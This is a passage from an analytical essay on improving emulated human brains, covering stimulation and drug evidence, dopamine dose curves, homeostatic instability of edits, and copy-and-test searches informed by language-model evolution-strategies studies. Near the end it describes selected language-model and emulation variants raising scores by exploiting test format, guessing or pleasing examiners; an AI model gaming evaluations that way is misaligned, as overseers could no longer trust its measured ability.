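Several striking results did not replicate in more careful studies. One study with 18 participants reported that direct current improved visual working memory by 1.03 standard deviations, equivalent to 15 IQ points. *TDCS over PPC or DLPFC does not improve visual working memory capacity* reports no improvement in a test of 48 people, with hypotheses published in advance. In *No facilitatory effects of transcranial random noise stimulation on motion processing*, Edwards, Ruhde and colleagues (2025) failed to reproduce a reported gain in motion perception from a current with random frequencies.

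The meta-analysis of alternating current found one of its larger benefits, 0.25 standard deviations, at theta frequency (4 to 7 cycles per second). But *No effects of the theta-frequency transcranial electrical stimulation* reports no reliable benefit in three standard working-memory tasks, in a sample that was large for this field. A 2026 review, *Sex Does Matter!*, cites an earlier analysis that found no reliable cognitive benefit from a single session of direct current.

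Calculation errors are probably not the main problem. *A Verification Report of Three Meta‐Analyses* (Alsalti, Hussey and colleagues, 2026) rechecked three other meta-analyses, on direct current brain stimulation and the learning of movements, and reproduced their average effects. But those averages would still be exaggerated if the results of the underlying studies were.

The failures are mainly evidence about what current through the scalp can do. Much of that current never reaches the brain, and the rest spreads widely. An engineer could apply exactly the intended change to an emulation's neurons. A stimulation method that fails in people might therefore still work in an emulation, though the failures remove much of the reason to expect it to.

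### Why the same setting helps some people and harms others

Working memory depends partly on neurons in the prefrontal cortex that keep firing after the thing to be remembered has gone. Dopamine affects these neurons through D1 receptors. According to *Neuromodulation of prefrontal cortex cognitive function in primates*, dopamine can make them respond more selectively to the location a monkey has to remember. Too much D1 stimulation, as happens under stress, silences prefrontal neurons and blocks new input, so the animal repeats its old response. Too little also impairs memory, so a graph of performance against D1 stimulation looks like an upside-down U.

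*A dopamine gradient controls access to distributed working memory* describes the closest existing equivalent to editing a receptor in an emulation. It presents a computer model of monkey cortex based on measurements of wiring and D1 receptors in different regions. As the strength of D1 stimulation varied, the activity that holds a memory showed the same upside-down U across the frontal and parietal cortex. The model represents each region with a few groups of neurons, so it can't show what would happen in a particular animal's brain.

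A simple formula shows why the average effect of a drug can be misleading. Suppose the best dopamine level is 10 in arbitrary units, a person's score falls by the square of their distance from it, and a drug raises everyone's level by 4.

| Starting level | Change in score with the drug | Change in score with the best personal dose |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | +16 | +16 |
| 8 | 0 | +4 |
| 10 | −16 | 0 |

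The drug's average effect is zero, though it helps one person a great deal and harms another just as much. Tailoring the dose to each person raises the average score by about 7, but the highest score stays at 10, where one person started.

Some human evidence fits this pattern. The review *Dynamic Network Connectivity* describes a study in which bromocriptine, a drug that stimulates dopamine receptors, improved the performance of people with low working-memory capacity and worsened that of people with high capacity. Researchers often explain such results by supposing that people with low capacity have too little dopamine.

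That explanation now looks doubtful. It relied partly on brain-scan studies of 11 and 22 people, which found that people with better working memory could make more dopamine. Van den Bosch, Hezemans and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence for absence of links*, scanned 94 people and found almost no correlation between the two. They measured dopamine production in the striatum, deep in the brain, so the explanation might still be right about the prefrontal cortex. But a memory test is evidently a poor guide to how much dopamine someone needs.

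There may also be more than one curve. *Prefrontal dopamine and behavioral flexibility* points out that rats did worse on a memory task when a drug blocked D1 receptors throughout the brain, but blocking them only in the medial prefrontal cortex did not impair rats on a nearly identical task. Some of the harm that researchers attributed to the prefrontal cortex may therefore have come from elsewhere in the brain.

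The best setting for one person can also depend on the task. Fallon, Zokaei and colleagues (2016), in *Dopamine Alters the Fidelity of Working Memory Representations according to Attentional Demands*, gave people cabergoline, which stimulates a different dopamine receptor, D2. On the drug, people remembered more accurately when there were no distractors, but less accurately when they had to ignore some. Other drugs have had no clear effect. *Neither Cholinergic Nor Dopaminergic Enhancement Improve Spatial Working Memory Precision in Humans* found no gain in how precisely people remembered locations, and described earlier results with bromocriptine as mixed.

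A healthy brain already adjusts its own dopamine from moment to moment. An emulation might also be able to change settings as it changes tasks, with one for proofreading in a quiet room and another for a noisy meeting, but this would help only if it worked better than the brain's own adjustments.

### Animals with altered genes

Genetic changes in animals have improved memory more clearly than drugs have in healthy people. The best-known example is the "Doogie" mice, which remember better because they have extra NR2B, a component of the NMDA receptor. This receptor opens fully only when it receives a signal while its own neuron is already active, so it can strengthen connections between neurons that are active together. Receptors with NR2B stay open longer, which allows a longer delay between the signal and the neuron's activity. NR2B declines as animals mature, and the extra gene partly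 reverses that decline.

In *Genetic Enhancement of Memory and Long-Term Potentiation but Not CA1 Long-Term Depression*, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2009) made the same change in rats and also improved their memory. This matters for emulation because changing one component improved memory in two species without redesigning the rest of the brain.

Later studies found that the mice reacted normally to brief pain but became more sensitive than other mice when an injection caused lasting inflammation. *Investigation of Molecular Mechanism of Chronic Pain in the Anterior Cingulate Cortex* traces the extra sensitivity to two regions involved in pain, the anterior cingulate cortex and the insula, where the mice also had extra NR2B. In mice with inflammation, drugs that blocked NR2B in the anterior cingulate cortex reduced the sensitivity.

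The extra pain might therefore be avoidable. An engineer could add NR2B to the emulation's hippocampus without changing the regions involved in pain. The operators could also give the emulation a virtual body that never becomes inflamed. But both remedies depend on knowing about the problem, which researchers found only because they tested for it.

Precise targeting would probably not remove every drawback. *Genes and signaling pathways involved in memory enhancement in mutant mice* describes mice with extra AC1, an enzyme that helps to strengthen synapses. They were better at recognising objects, but took longer to learn that a place where they had received shocks had become safe. Inhibiting calcineurin, an enzyme that helps to weaken synapses, had similar effects. If the same stronger synapses preserve both the useful memory and the outdated fear, then restricting the change to fewer cells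 won't preserve the memory without also preserving the fear.

Better memory in a mouse is also weak evidence that the same change would improve a person's thinking. Laboratory mice live in bare cages and take short tests, so researchers could easily miss an impairment in social judgement or long-term planning.

### Why an emulation might respond better

Existing treatments are very imprecise. Some electrodes in the alternating-current studies covered 35 square centimetres. If each square millimetre of cortex contains about 77,000 neurons, as in the test circuit researchers use to measure simulation speed, such an electrode sits over some 270 million neurons, not counting the extra cortex in the folds. A drug reaches the whole brain and the rest of the body. In an emulation, an engineer could instead change one receptor on one type of neuron in one region.

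Drugs can also harm organs other than the brain, which limits how much anyone can safely take. Methylphenidate, for example, raised blood pressure in the exam trial. An emulation without a heart or liver would avoid this limit, but an accurate one would still reproduce any harm that too much dopamine does to thought.

Changes to an emulation would be quicker to undo. A drug takes hours to wear off, while an engineer could restore a receptor's old value at the next step of the program. Synapses that had changed in the meantime would stay changed, so fully reversing the change would require going back to a saved copy.

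Finding the right dose for each individual would also be much easier. A conventional trial needs about 400 people in each group to detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, and it gives only the average response. With an emulation, operators could run copies from the same saved state at different doses and compare them. They could also read the emulation's dopamine levels instead of estimating them from a memory test.

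This suggests that tuning could do more for an emulation than the results in people indicate. A treatment that helps half of an emulation's circuits and harms the other half might have no overall effect, but an engineer could apply it only to the half it helps.

### Why the gains might stay small

The other explanation for the small effects is that healthy brains are already close to their best settings. Near the optimum, small adjustments barely change performance and large ones make it worse. If so, more precise tools would not help much.

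The two explanations predict different results for people whose brains are further from their best. Stimulants seem to help children who have ADHD or too little sleep much more than they help other children. If drugs did little only because they are imprecise, they should do just as little for everyone. This suggests that at least part of the limit lies in the healthy brain rather than in the method of delivery.

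Personal dosing has a similar limit. In the example with three dopamine levels, it raised everyone to a score that one person already had. Such tuning could make an average emulation as good as a talented person at certain tasks, but it would not take anyone beyond the human range.

The altered mice are the strongest evidence that some settings are not already at their best. Evolution could have given adult mice more NR2B but didn't, which suggests that more NR2B has a drawback in the wild. Some drawbacks, such as greater pain after an injury, may not matter for an emulation. Other settings could also be evolutionary compromises that an emulation doesn't need.

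Drugs have also tested only a few settings, mostly one or two at a time, and a brain can be at its best for each setting separately without being at its best overall. Suppose that x and y are changes to two settings of an emulation, and that its performance changes by

4xy − x² − y²

Raising either setting alone by 1 lowers performance by 1, but raising both by 1 improves it by 2. An engineer who tested the settings separately would therefore leave both unchanged.

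Nobody knows how common such combinations are in real brains. We can learn almost nothing about them from single-drug results, and finding them by trial and error would be a large task. An emulation with only 1,000 adjustable settings would have 499,500 pairs to test, and trying groups of three or different amounts of change to each setting would require many more tests.

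## How altered settings could destabilise an emulated brain

A badly chosen edit to an emulated brain could cause seizures, psychosis or a slow change in what the emulation wants. Brains have several ways of keeping their activity within a working range, and an accurate emulation would have them too. Whether an edit is safe depends largely on how these mechanisms respond to it.

### How a brain keeps its activity in range

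About four fifths of the neurons in the cortex are excitatory, meaning they make other neurons more likely to fire. The rest are inhibitory and make other neurons less likely to fire. Excitatory neurons mostly excite each other, so without inhibition their activity would reinforce itself.

Suppose r is the average firing rate, I is the input from outside, and E and H are the strengths of excitation and inhibition within the network. Activity settles where

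r = I + E × r − H × r, or r = I / (1 − E + H)

If E is 5 and H is 4.5, activity settles at 2I. Strengthening the excitatory synapses by 5% doubles it to 4I, and strengthening them by 8% raises it to 10I. At 10% there is no stable level, and activity grows until the neurons can't fire any faster, which is roughly what happens in a seizure. A small change has a large effect because excitation and inhibition are both strong and almost cancel out. Real cortex seems to be similarly sensitive. In 1989 Yael Chagnac-Amitai and Barry Connors found that weakening inhibition by 10 to 20% in slices of rat cortex let synchronised firing spread through the tissue.

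It can be hard to predict whether an edit will make a brain more or less excitable. Most people with Dravet syndrome, a severe childhood epilepsy, have only one working copy of the gene for a sodium channel that helps neurons fire. Losing half of these channels weakens inhibition rather than calming the brain, because inhibitory neurons depend on them most. The review *Genetic Convergence of Autism Spectrum Disorder and Epilepsy* notes that mutations can destabilise networks whether they increase or decrease a channel's function.

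Inhibition works within milliseconds, while a second mechanism, homeostatic plasticity, takes hours to days. Stolting and Beer (2026), in *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?*, describe it as a family of processes by which neurons sense their own activity and adjust their synapses and ion channels to avoid firing too much or too little for long. (Ion channels are pores that carry electric current across a cell's membrane.) In 1998 Gina Turrigiano and colleagues used a drug to block inhibition in cultured rat neurons. The neurons fired much more at first, but two days later their firing was close to normal, even with the drug still present.

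O’Leary, Williams and colleagues, in *Cell types, network homeostasis and pathological compensation*, model how a neuron could do this by monitoring calcium, which enters the cell when it fires:

τ × dm/dt = target calcium − actual calcium

Here m is the amount of messenger RNA, the template from which the cell makes ion channels, and τ sets how slowly m changes. If the neuron fires too little, calcium falls below the target, m rises and the cell makes more channels. The adjustment stops only when calcium returns to the target.

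Sleep may be a third mechanism. Giulio Tononi and Chiara Cirelli propose that learning strengthens synapses overall during the day and that sleep weakens them again. In 2017 their group measured 6,920 synapses in mouse cortex and found that the area of contact between the two cells at a synapse was about 18% smaller after sleep than after time awake. But sleep can't do all the rebalancing, because in 2016 Keith Hengen, Turrigiano and colleagues found that neurons in the visual cortex of rats returned to their usual firing rates only while the animals were awake.

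### How compensation can cancel an edit or make it worse

Suppose a neuron's firing rate equals its sensitivity multiplied by its input. Its sensitivity is 10, its input is 1 and its target rate is 10. An engineer who wants a calmer emulation halves the input, and the rate drops to 5. Over the next few days the neuron doubles its sensitivity, which brings the rate back to 10 and cancels the edit's effect. If the engineer then restores the original input, the rate jumps to 20, twice the target.

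Alcohol strengthens inhibition, and a heavy drinker's brain adapts by becoming more excitable. Suddenly stopping can then cause seizures within a day or two. Returning an emulation's setting to its old value can likewise be more dangerous than the original edit. Loading a copy saved before the edit avoids this problem because it also restores the brain's old sensitivity.

Compensation itself can also do harm, because a neuron that monitors only calcium can't always distinguish one firing pattern from another. O'Leary and colleagues deleted single types of ion channel from model neurons. One neuron that normally fired in bursts fell silent when it lost a calcium channel. Feedback returned its calcium to the target level, but the neuron then fired steadily instead of in bursts. A different neuron that lost the same channel only fired faster at first, but compensation then silenced it completely.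 A test straight after the deletion would have shown only the faster firing.

Srikanth and Narayanan (2023), in *Heterogeneous off-target impact of ion-channel deletion on intrinsic properties*, found similar side effects in 78 models of hippocampal neurons. They deleted each of 11 ion channels in turn. Compensation restored calcium to its target but also changed other properties, such as how readily the neurons fired, and the changes differed from neuron to neuron.

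Stolting and Beer asked when this kind of feedback can repair a whole circuit, given that each neuron senses only its own activity. They built 100 simplified circuits of three neurons that fire in a fixed order, disturbed two settings in each and searched for feedback rules that would restore the order. For 71 circuits, they found a rule that worked after every disturbance they tried. For 26, the rules they found worked after only some disturbances, and for three they found no rule that worked. A rule succeeded when the neurons' average activity happened to differ between the right order and the wrong ones. Otherwise, feedback could push even a working circuit into the wrong order.

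Engineers could switch off an emulation's homeostatic plasticity to stop it from cancelling their edits. But learning would then gradually upset the balance of neural activity, because strengthening the synapses between neurons that fire together makes them fire together even more.

### Twenty million versions of one circuit

*Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters* (Prinz, Bucher and Marder, 2004) tested whether a neural circuit that depends on balance needs one correct value for each of its settings. It examined the pyloric circuit, a small group of neurons that drives stomach muscles in lobsters and crabs. These neurons fire in bursts in a fixed order, so it is easy to see whether the circuit works.

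Prinz and colleagues modelled a lobster neural circuit as three neurons joined by seven synapses, with five or six possible strengths for each synapse and five or six versions of each neuron. They simulated all 20,250,000 combinations, and about 20% fired in the right order. The team then compared these with recordings from 99 lobsters on 15 measures, such as the length of each burst. They found that 452,516 circuits, or 2.2% of the total, were within the normal range on all 15.

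In these circuits, six of the seven synapses could have any strength from zero to the maximum tested, but the seventh had to be weak. Two of the circuits had almost identical rhythms even though every setting compared differed between them by a factor of three or more.

Nowotny and Rabinovich, in *Models Wagging the Dog*, questioned whether a database of models can adequately show how real circuits are built. But measurements from animals give the result some independent support. *Thermal acclimation and habitat-dependent differences in temperature robustness*, a study of crabs, cites twofold to sixfold differences in how strongly neurons of the same type express their ion-channel genes.

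Despite this result, engineers may not be able to change settings freely. For example, a circuit might have two settings, each between 0 and 10, and work only if they differ by less than 1. Across all working circuits, either setting can have any value, but if one is 5, the other must be between 4 and 6.

*Training deep neural density estimators to identify mechanistic models of neural dynamics* found that in a model of the pyloric circuit with 31 adjustable settings, many settings varied widely across working circuits, but each had to stay within a narrow range when the others were held constant. Choosing each setting separately from the range found in working circuits rarely produced a circuit that worked. A continuous path of settings connected two very different working circuits. The rhythm hardly changed along this path, but moving off it soon destroyed the rhythm.

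Engineers might be able to change an emulation's settings a great deal if they changed them together in the right proportions. Changing one setting alone, which is the simplest experiment, could break a circuit that would tolerate the coordinated change. Copying a successful edit from one person's emulation to another's would also be risky, because the best value for one setting depends on the others.

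Some settings need more care than others. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* describes tests on 100 model pyloric circuits with similar rhythms. In all of them, random changes to the neurons' own ion channels disrupted the rhythm more than equally large changes to the synapses. This may not hold for the cortex, because the model circuits have only inhibitory synapses, while the cortex relies on a balance between excitation and inhibition.

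### Weaknesses that appear only under stress

A circuit can seem normal after a change but be easier to disrupt. *Temperature compensation in a small rhythmic circuit* (Alonso and Marder, 2020) describes 36 model pyloric circuits that keep their rhythm from 10°C to 25°C. The contribution of each ion channel changes with temperature, so a circuit might tolerate the loss of one channel when cold but not when warm.

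*Repeated applications of high potassium elicit long-term changes in a motor circuit* (Rue, Alonso and Marder, 2022) reports hidden changes in real crab neurons. The researchers bathed the neurons for 20 minutes in fluid with 2.5 times the normal amount of potassium. The neurons fell silent and then slowly recovered. Back in normal fluid they fired just as they had before, but they recovered faster from the next dose, even after a three-hour rest. A treatment with the opposite effect erased this gain. This hidden change was helpful, but a harmful one would be just as hard to see under normal conditions.

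Perturbations can also reveal differences between neural circuits that seem identical, as *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* points out. Crabs with almost identical rhythms stop producing them at different temperatures. *Hidden synaptic differences in a neural circuit underlie differential behavioral susceptibility* reports that some sea slugs swim much worse than others after the same nerve injury, because of differences in synaptic strength that have no visible effect in healthy animals. An edited emulation would therefore need to be tested when tired, frightened or overworked as well as when comfortable.

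We can't use the pyloric circuit to estimate how often edits to a human brain would fail, because it has only about a dozen neurons and one main function. A human brain has far more ways to compensate, but no single output that shows whether it is working.

### What has happened to people

Treatments that change dopamine show how altering one setting can affect a human mind. In 2019 Lauren Moran and colleagues examined the records of about 222,000 Americans aged 13 to 25 who had started taking methylphenidate or amphetamine for ADHD. About one in 650 developed psychosis, a loss of contact with reality that often involves delusions or hallucinations. The rate was 0.10% for methylphenidate and 0.21% for amphetamine. Because everyone in the study took a stimulant, it can't show how many would have become psychotic without one. In 2024 Moran's group found that people prescribed high doses of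 amphetamine had about five times the odds of a first episode of psychosis or mania compared with people who took none.

Dopamine agonists, which stimulate dopamine receptors directly, can change what people want. Doctors prescribe them to help people with Parkinson's disease move. In 2010 Daniel Weintraub and colleagues reported that, among 3,090 patients, 17.1% of those taking an agonist had an impulse-control disorder, such as compulsive gambling, buying, eating or sexual behaviour, compared with 6.9% of the others. Jean-Christophe Corvol and colleagues later followed 411 patients and estimated that about 52% of those who had ever taken an agonist developed such a problem within five years, compared with 12% of those who had never taken one.

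Parkinson's disease damages the dopamine system, so healthy brains might respond differently to dopamine agonists. But people also take these drugs for restless legs syndrome, usually at lower doses, and Cornelius and colleagues found impulse-control disorders in 17 of 100 people treated for it.

Deep brain stimulation sends current through electrodes implanted in the brain. In 2006 Yasin Temel and colleagues reviewed studies of Parkinson's patients who had received stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus, a small region involved in movement. They found depression in 8% and mania, or a milder form of it, in 4%. The disease, the surgery or changes in medication may have caused some of these cases.

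The effects of stimulation are clearer when doctors can switch them on and off. In 1999 Boulos-Paul Bejjani and colleagues described a 65-year-old woman with an electrode that relieved her symptoms. When doctors stimulated a point two millimetres lower, she became deeply sad within seconds and said she no longer wanted to live. The feeling disappeared within 90 seconds after they switched off the current. Stimulation can also change people's tastes. Mariska Mantione and colleagues reported in 2014 that a man treated for obsessive-compulsive disorder developed a passion for Johnny Cash's music, which faded whenever his stimulator's battery ran down.

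Most patients in these studies had no such problems, so changing one setting does not usually ruin a mind. But doctors chose doses and currents they expected patients to tolerate, and an engineer looking for large improvements would probably have to make bigger changes.

### Fast and slow failures

Some of these problems appear immediately and others take months. The table's figure for sleep loss comes from a 2018 review by Flavie Waters and colleagues.

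| Change | Problem | Typical delay |
|---|---|---|
| Brain stimulation two millimetres too low | Despair | Seconds |
| No sleep | Hallucinations, then delusions | Two to five days |
| Stimulants for ADHD | Psychosis | About four months |
| Dopamine agonists for restless legs | Impulse-control disorders | About nine months |

Even a short test would catch a seizure or sudden despair, and operators could pause the emulation immediately. But a test of a few subjective days would miss most cases of the last two problems. A test for those problems would also have to give the emulation opportunities to develop them, such as access to gambling if the test is meant to detect compulsive gambling. It would be useless if the emulation's synapses were frozen, because slow failures often depend on how synapses change.

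Running the emulation faster would shorten the wait. Five subjective years would take less than two days at a speed factor of 1,000, and a year at a factor of 5. If each subjective hour at the slower speed costs $8,000, as one estimate for current chips suggests, a single five-year test would cost about $350 million.

A gradual change in values is especially hard to catch, because the emulation may approve of it. Someone who has come to love gambling may sincerely describe it as a new hobby. People's values also change as they grow older or recover from depression, so not every such change is a failure. It is a failure if an edit unintentionally makes someone want things they would have rejected beforehand.

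### Changes that are safe only separately

Two edits that are harmless separately can be disastrous together, because they use up the same safety margin. In the simple model of excitation and inhibition, strengthening excitation by 5% doubles activity, and weakening inhibition by 5% raises it by about 80%. Doing both raises activity twentyfold.

Doctors know this problem from drug interactions. Monoamine oxidase inhibitors and selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors (SSRIs) are two kinds of antidepressant that increase the effect of serotonin in different ways. Many people take one or the other safely, but taking both can cause high fever, seizures and death.

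A brain's own compensation for one change can also leave it less able to tolerate another. Gorur-Shandilya, Marder and O'Leary (2020), in *Activity-dependent compensation of cell size is vulnerable to targeted deletion*, show that feedback on calcium can keep a model neuron working as it grows, but that this compensation can fail if particular ion channels are lost. An enlarged emulation might similarly work well until it was destabilised by a second edit that an ordinary brain would tolerate. Engineers therefore couldn't rely on a list of approved edits and would have to test each new one on the already edited emulation.

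### Errors in the emulation itself

An emulation might be unstable before anyone tries to improve it. Large errors in its forward dynamics would probably show up quickly, as silence or seizures. Small errors in its update rules would be harder to spot. Their effects might resemble those of long-term medication. People who take benzodiazepines can hold a conversation and later remember little of it, and over several weeks SSRIs can change how people respond emotionally.

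Some errors in the settings would hardly matter. For example, people naturally have different versions of COMT, an enzyme that breaks down dopamine. A 2008 meta-analysis by Jennifer Barnett and colleagues found that the best-known difference between these versions has at most a tiny effect on cognitive test scores.

Other errors could be worse than the effects of any drug. A drug acts on a brain whose homeostatic plasticity still works, but an emulation's errors might be in the homeostatic rules themselves. The emulation's activity could then drift into states that no living brain can reach and that no doctor would have experience treating.

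Errors would also make edits harder to judge. If an edited emulation became irritable after six months, the cause could be the edit, a flaw in the original program or the two combined. Running an unedited copy for the same period would help to identify the cause. If the copy became irritable too, the edit would probably not be the main cause.

### Saved copies, gradual change and outside observers

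Restoring a saved copy is the most powerful safeguard, because it reverses everything an edit has done inside the emulation. But it can't recover money the emulation has gambled away, and it doesn't settle what the operators owe to the damaged copy. It also requires a copy from before the problem began. If a disorder takes nine months to appear, operators who keep only the last six months of copies will have no healthy copy to restore.

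Gradual changes let operators stop at the first sign of trouble, which is why doctors often increase doses in steps. But homeostatic plasticity can hide the harm from each small step until the brain can no longer compensate. Operators could reduce this risk by waiting for compensation to finish after each step and then testing the emulation under stress. They would still need to change the settings in the right direction, because many small steps away from working settings have the same result as one large step.

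Outside observers can notice changes that the person misses. In 2015 Lewis and colleagues reported that six of 27 Parkinson's patients, but ten of 23 caregivers, thought brain stimulation had changed the patient's personality. But observers also get used to slow changes, and some might welcome a harmful one, as an employer might if emulated workers stopped wanting time off. Observers could also fail to keep up with a fast emulation, because at a speed factor of 1,000, weekly checks would be 19 subjective years apart.

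Operators could also run the version saved before the edit and ask it to judge the result. Albert Leentjens and colleagues faced a similar question in 2004 with a Parkinson's patient. With his brain stimulator on, he could move but was manic and ran up debts, while with it off he was rational but severely disabled. The doctors let him decide while it was off, and he chose to have it on and live in a psychiatric hospital. The edit would likewise not have affected the judgement of an emulation's earlier version, but that version would never have experienced life with the change.

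## Searching for better versions by copying and testing

Engineers who can't predict which changes will improve an emulation could make many changes and keep whichever one works. The procedure has four steps:

1. Copy the emulation many times.
2. Make a different random change to each copy. The altered copies are called variants.
3. Give every variant the same tests.
4. Keep the variant with the best score and start again from it.

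Copying and testing needs no theory of how the brain works. Engineers only have to know what they want and how to measure it, just as farmers bred cows that gave more milk long before anyone knew what a gene was. Unlike farmers, the engineers don't have to wait for a variant to grow up.

Another way to use selection is to choose the most able people to emulate. Hanson expects copies of the 1,000 most productive people to earn most of the wages in a society of emulations, and compares them to billionaires, heads of state and Olympic gold medallists. The highest IQ among 1,000 randomly chosen people would be about 149. Choosing people doesn't alter their brains, so it can't produce anyone better than the best person available. A search by copying and testing could start from that person and might go further. This is harder, because a randomly altered brain is probably worse than the original,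 whereas a randomly chosen person is average.

### How much the best variant gains

If the variants' abilities follow a normal distribution, the expected gain from choosing the top scorer is

m + r × e(n)

Here m is the average effect of a change, r is the correlation between a variant's test score and its true ability, and e(n) is how far above the average the best of n variants is expected to be. The gain, m, and e(n) are all measured in standard deviations of the variants' true ability.

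Suppose the changes lower ability by 2 standard deviations on average, so m = −2. About 23 variants in 1,000 will be better than the original. The table shows the expected gain from choosing the top scorer, first with perfect tests (r = 1) and then with tests in which only a quarter of the variance in scores reflects real differences in ability (r = √0.25 = 0.5).

| Variants tested | e(n) | Gain with perfect tests | Gain with poor tests |
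|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | −0.5 | −1.2 |
| 100 | 2.5 | +0.5 | −0.7 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | +1.2 | −0.4 |

If the tests are poor, the top scorer among 1,000 variants is expected to be worse than the original, because much of its score is due to luck. Engineers who retested it carefully would probably discover this and keep the original, leaving them with no improvement.

Testing more variants is an inefficient remedy because e(n) grows very slowly. With the poor tests, engineers would need nearly 20,000 variants to break even. Testing each of the 1,000 variants four times would work better. If the errors in the four tests are independent, r rises to 0.76 and the expected loss of 0.4 becomes an expected gain of about 0.45. Testing 4,000 variants once each takes the same effort but still gives an expected loss of 0.2.

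This problem already affects searches for better artificial neural networks. Cendra, Ezzerg and colleagues (2026), in *Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?*, tested 200 variants of a small language model on school mathematics problems. Among the top variants, scores on the problems used for selection rose from about 80% to 88%, but accuracy on new problems stayed at about 68%. On a harder set, the variant chosen from an even smaller model averaged 44.6% on the selection problems, while the unaltered model averaged 37.0%. But on new problems the chosen variant scored 28.6% and the unaltered model scored 30.7%. Using 1,000 selection problems instead of 200 improved the results on the easier set.

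Smaller changes would do less harm, but the differences between variants would be harder to detect. Suppose halving the size of a change halves the spread of its effects and quarters the average harm. With the poor tests, the top-scoring variant of 1,000 is then expected to be about 0.05 worse than the original instead of 0.4. In this example, no size of change gives an expected gain unless the tests improve.

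### Random changes to artificial neural networks

The closest existing equivalent to searching for a better emulation uses large language models, which engineers also can't easily improve by editing individual parts. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) made 30 variants of a model in each round by randomly altering all of its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. They tested each variant, then moved the original a small step towards a weighted average of the 30 changes, counting changes with above-average scores positively and the others negatively.

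One task was to reach a target number by arithmetic, such as making 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3. A model with 3 billion weights improved from 10% to 60.5% correct, while the best standard training method tested reached 32.5%. Earlier searches of this kind had used 10,000 or more variants per round on much smaller networks.

Averaging variants of a model can improve it even when every variant is worse than the original. Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, trained a model with 7 billion weights on small Sudoku puzzles. At first, random changes had little effect on the average score. By the 500th round, changes of the same size lowered it by several standard deviations. For much of the training, none of the 30 variants in a round scored higher than the model they were copied from, yet the model kept improving. It improved less when they instead moved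 it a small step towards the best variant in each round.

Each random change moves the model a little in a useful direction and a long way in useless ones. The useless movements differ between variants, so averaging N variants shrinks them by a factor of √N, while the useful movement stays the same size. After averaging, a model with d weights moves roughly √(d/N) units in useless directions for each unit in the useful one. With 7 billion weights and 30 variants, that is about 15,000 units, which the language model tolerates surprisingly well. With a human brain's 170 trillion synapses and the same number of variants, it is about 2.4 million, and nobody knows whether a brain could tolerate that.

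*Hyper-ES* (2026) gives a more pessimistic assessment of searching so many settings at once. It describes direct random search of large language models as ineffective and unstable, because the number of variants grows far more slowly than the number of weights. Its method searches only a few promising directions instead.

Some networks seem to have many improved versions that differ from them only slightly. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) made up to 5,000 random variants of a language model, kept the best 50 and had them vote on each answer. This often worked as well as standard training. Helpful changes were common in large models but rare in small ones, and the method failed on untrained models. The changes that helped most with one task tended to hurt performance on others.

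Having 50 variants vote improves the group's answers without improving any single variant. On one mathematics test, 50 variants of a small model scored 59.7% together, while the best single variant scored 48.5%. Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, got similar gains without changing the weights. They gave each copy of a model a fixed random preference for some words over others, then selected copies and had them vote. Accuracy on a mathematics test rose from 63.3% to 81.3%, compared with 74.7% for a similar search that altered the weights. Better networks may still exist with slightly different weights, but these gains don't prove it.

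A search can also damage abilities that nobody is testing. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, applied the averaging method to the arithmetic task and also tracked the model's performance on a separate test of everyday reasoning. The model stopped improving at arithmetic after about 200 rounds, but its everyday reasoning kept declining, eventually by about 10%. A standard training method caused no such decline. The study used only one model and one additional test, so the size of the effect may not be typical.

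### How far the network results carry over

Language models resemble emulations in the ways that matter most for copying and testing. Engineers can copy them exactly, change any number in them and repeat a test under identical conditions. The success of random search in networks with billions of weights therefore weakens the claim that people must understand a system before they can improve it.

But these searches mostly bring out abilities that training has already made possible. Gan and Isola showed this in small networks that predict how a curve will continue. A network trained on many kinds of curve had random variants that were better at continuing a straight line. An untrained network had no good variants nearby, and one trained only on straight lines had no room to improve. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) found that training a language model from scratch by random changes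 requires very large numbers of variants.

Even existing abilities can be hard to find. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) searched random variants of 18 language models. It found specialists only in behaviours that a wide range of settings could produce, and none in the three behaviours with the narrowest ranges, which included talking like a pirate.

An adult brain has also learned from varied experience, so the network results make it plausible that a random search could find versions of an emulation that are better at particular tasks. The results are weaker evidence that the search could find a mind with greater general ability than any human. A language model that solves 10% of arithmetic puzzles can improve a lot, but a gifted mathematician may already be close to the best a human brain can do.

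Testing is also much easier for language models. The Sudoku experiment tested 15,000 variants on 800 puzzles each, for a total of 12 million attempts. At a minute per puzzle, an emulation and its variants would need a combined 23 subjective years to make as many attempts. A language model's weights stay fixed during a test, whereas an emulated brain keeps learning and compensating for the modification being tested, so its first-day score may not last.

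### Obstacles to searching a brain

The engineers would first have to decide what to vary. Random changes to individual synapses would mostly scramble what the person has learned. Changes to broader settings, such as the strength of one receptor throughout a region, are closer to what genetic mutations do, and there are far fewer of these settings than synapses.

Random search is also bad at finding improvements that need several changes at once. Suppose an improvement requires raising or lowering five particular settings out of 1,000, and each change does nothing by itself. A variant with five settings changed at random has about one chance in 260 trillion of getting all five right. The search is much easier if each correct change helps a little, because the engineers can then find them one at a time.

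Good changes may also fail to combine. When Dufour and colleagues averaged the weights of their selected variants into a single model, accuracy on the arithmetic task rose only from 66.6% to 68.4%, and on the mathematics test it fell from 63.3% to 62.0%. Engineers could have the same problem if they tried to merge a variant with better memory and one with better concentration.

Another danger is that the tests may reward the wrong thing. In one of Dufour and colleagues' experiments, a small language model had to classify chemical reactions. The selected variants scored 24.9%, much higher than votes among the unaltered model's own answers, but largely because they named the most common type of reaction 76% of the time. Naming that type every time would have scored 31.9%. Similarly, about three fifths of the gain that Gan and Isola measured on one set of school problems came from putting answers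 in the required format.

Variants of an emulation could raise their scores in similar ways. One might do better on an intelligence test because it guesses instead of leaving blanks, or because it cares more about pleasing the examiner. Many rounds of selection could produce an emulation that is excellent at tests but no better at research. Engineers could vary the tests and include real work, but real work is harder to score, which lowers r.

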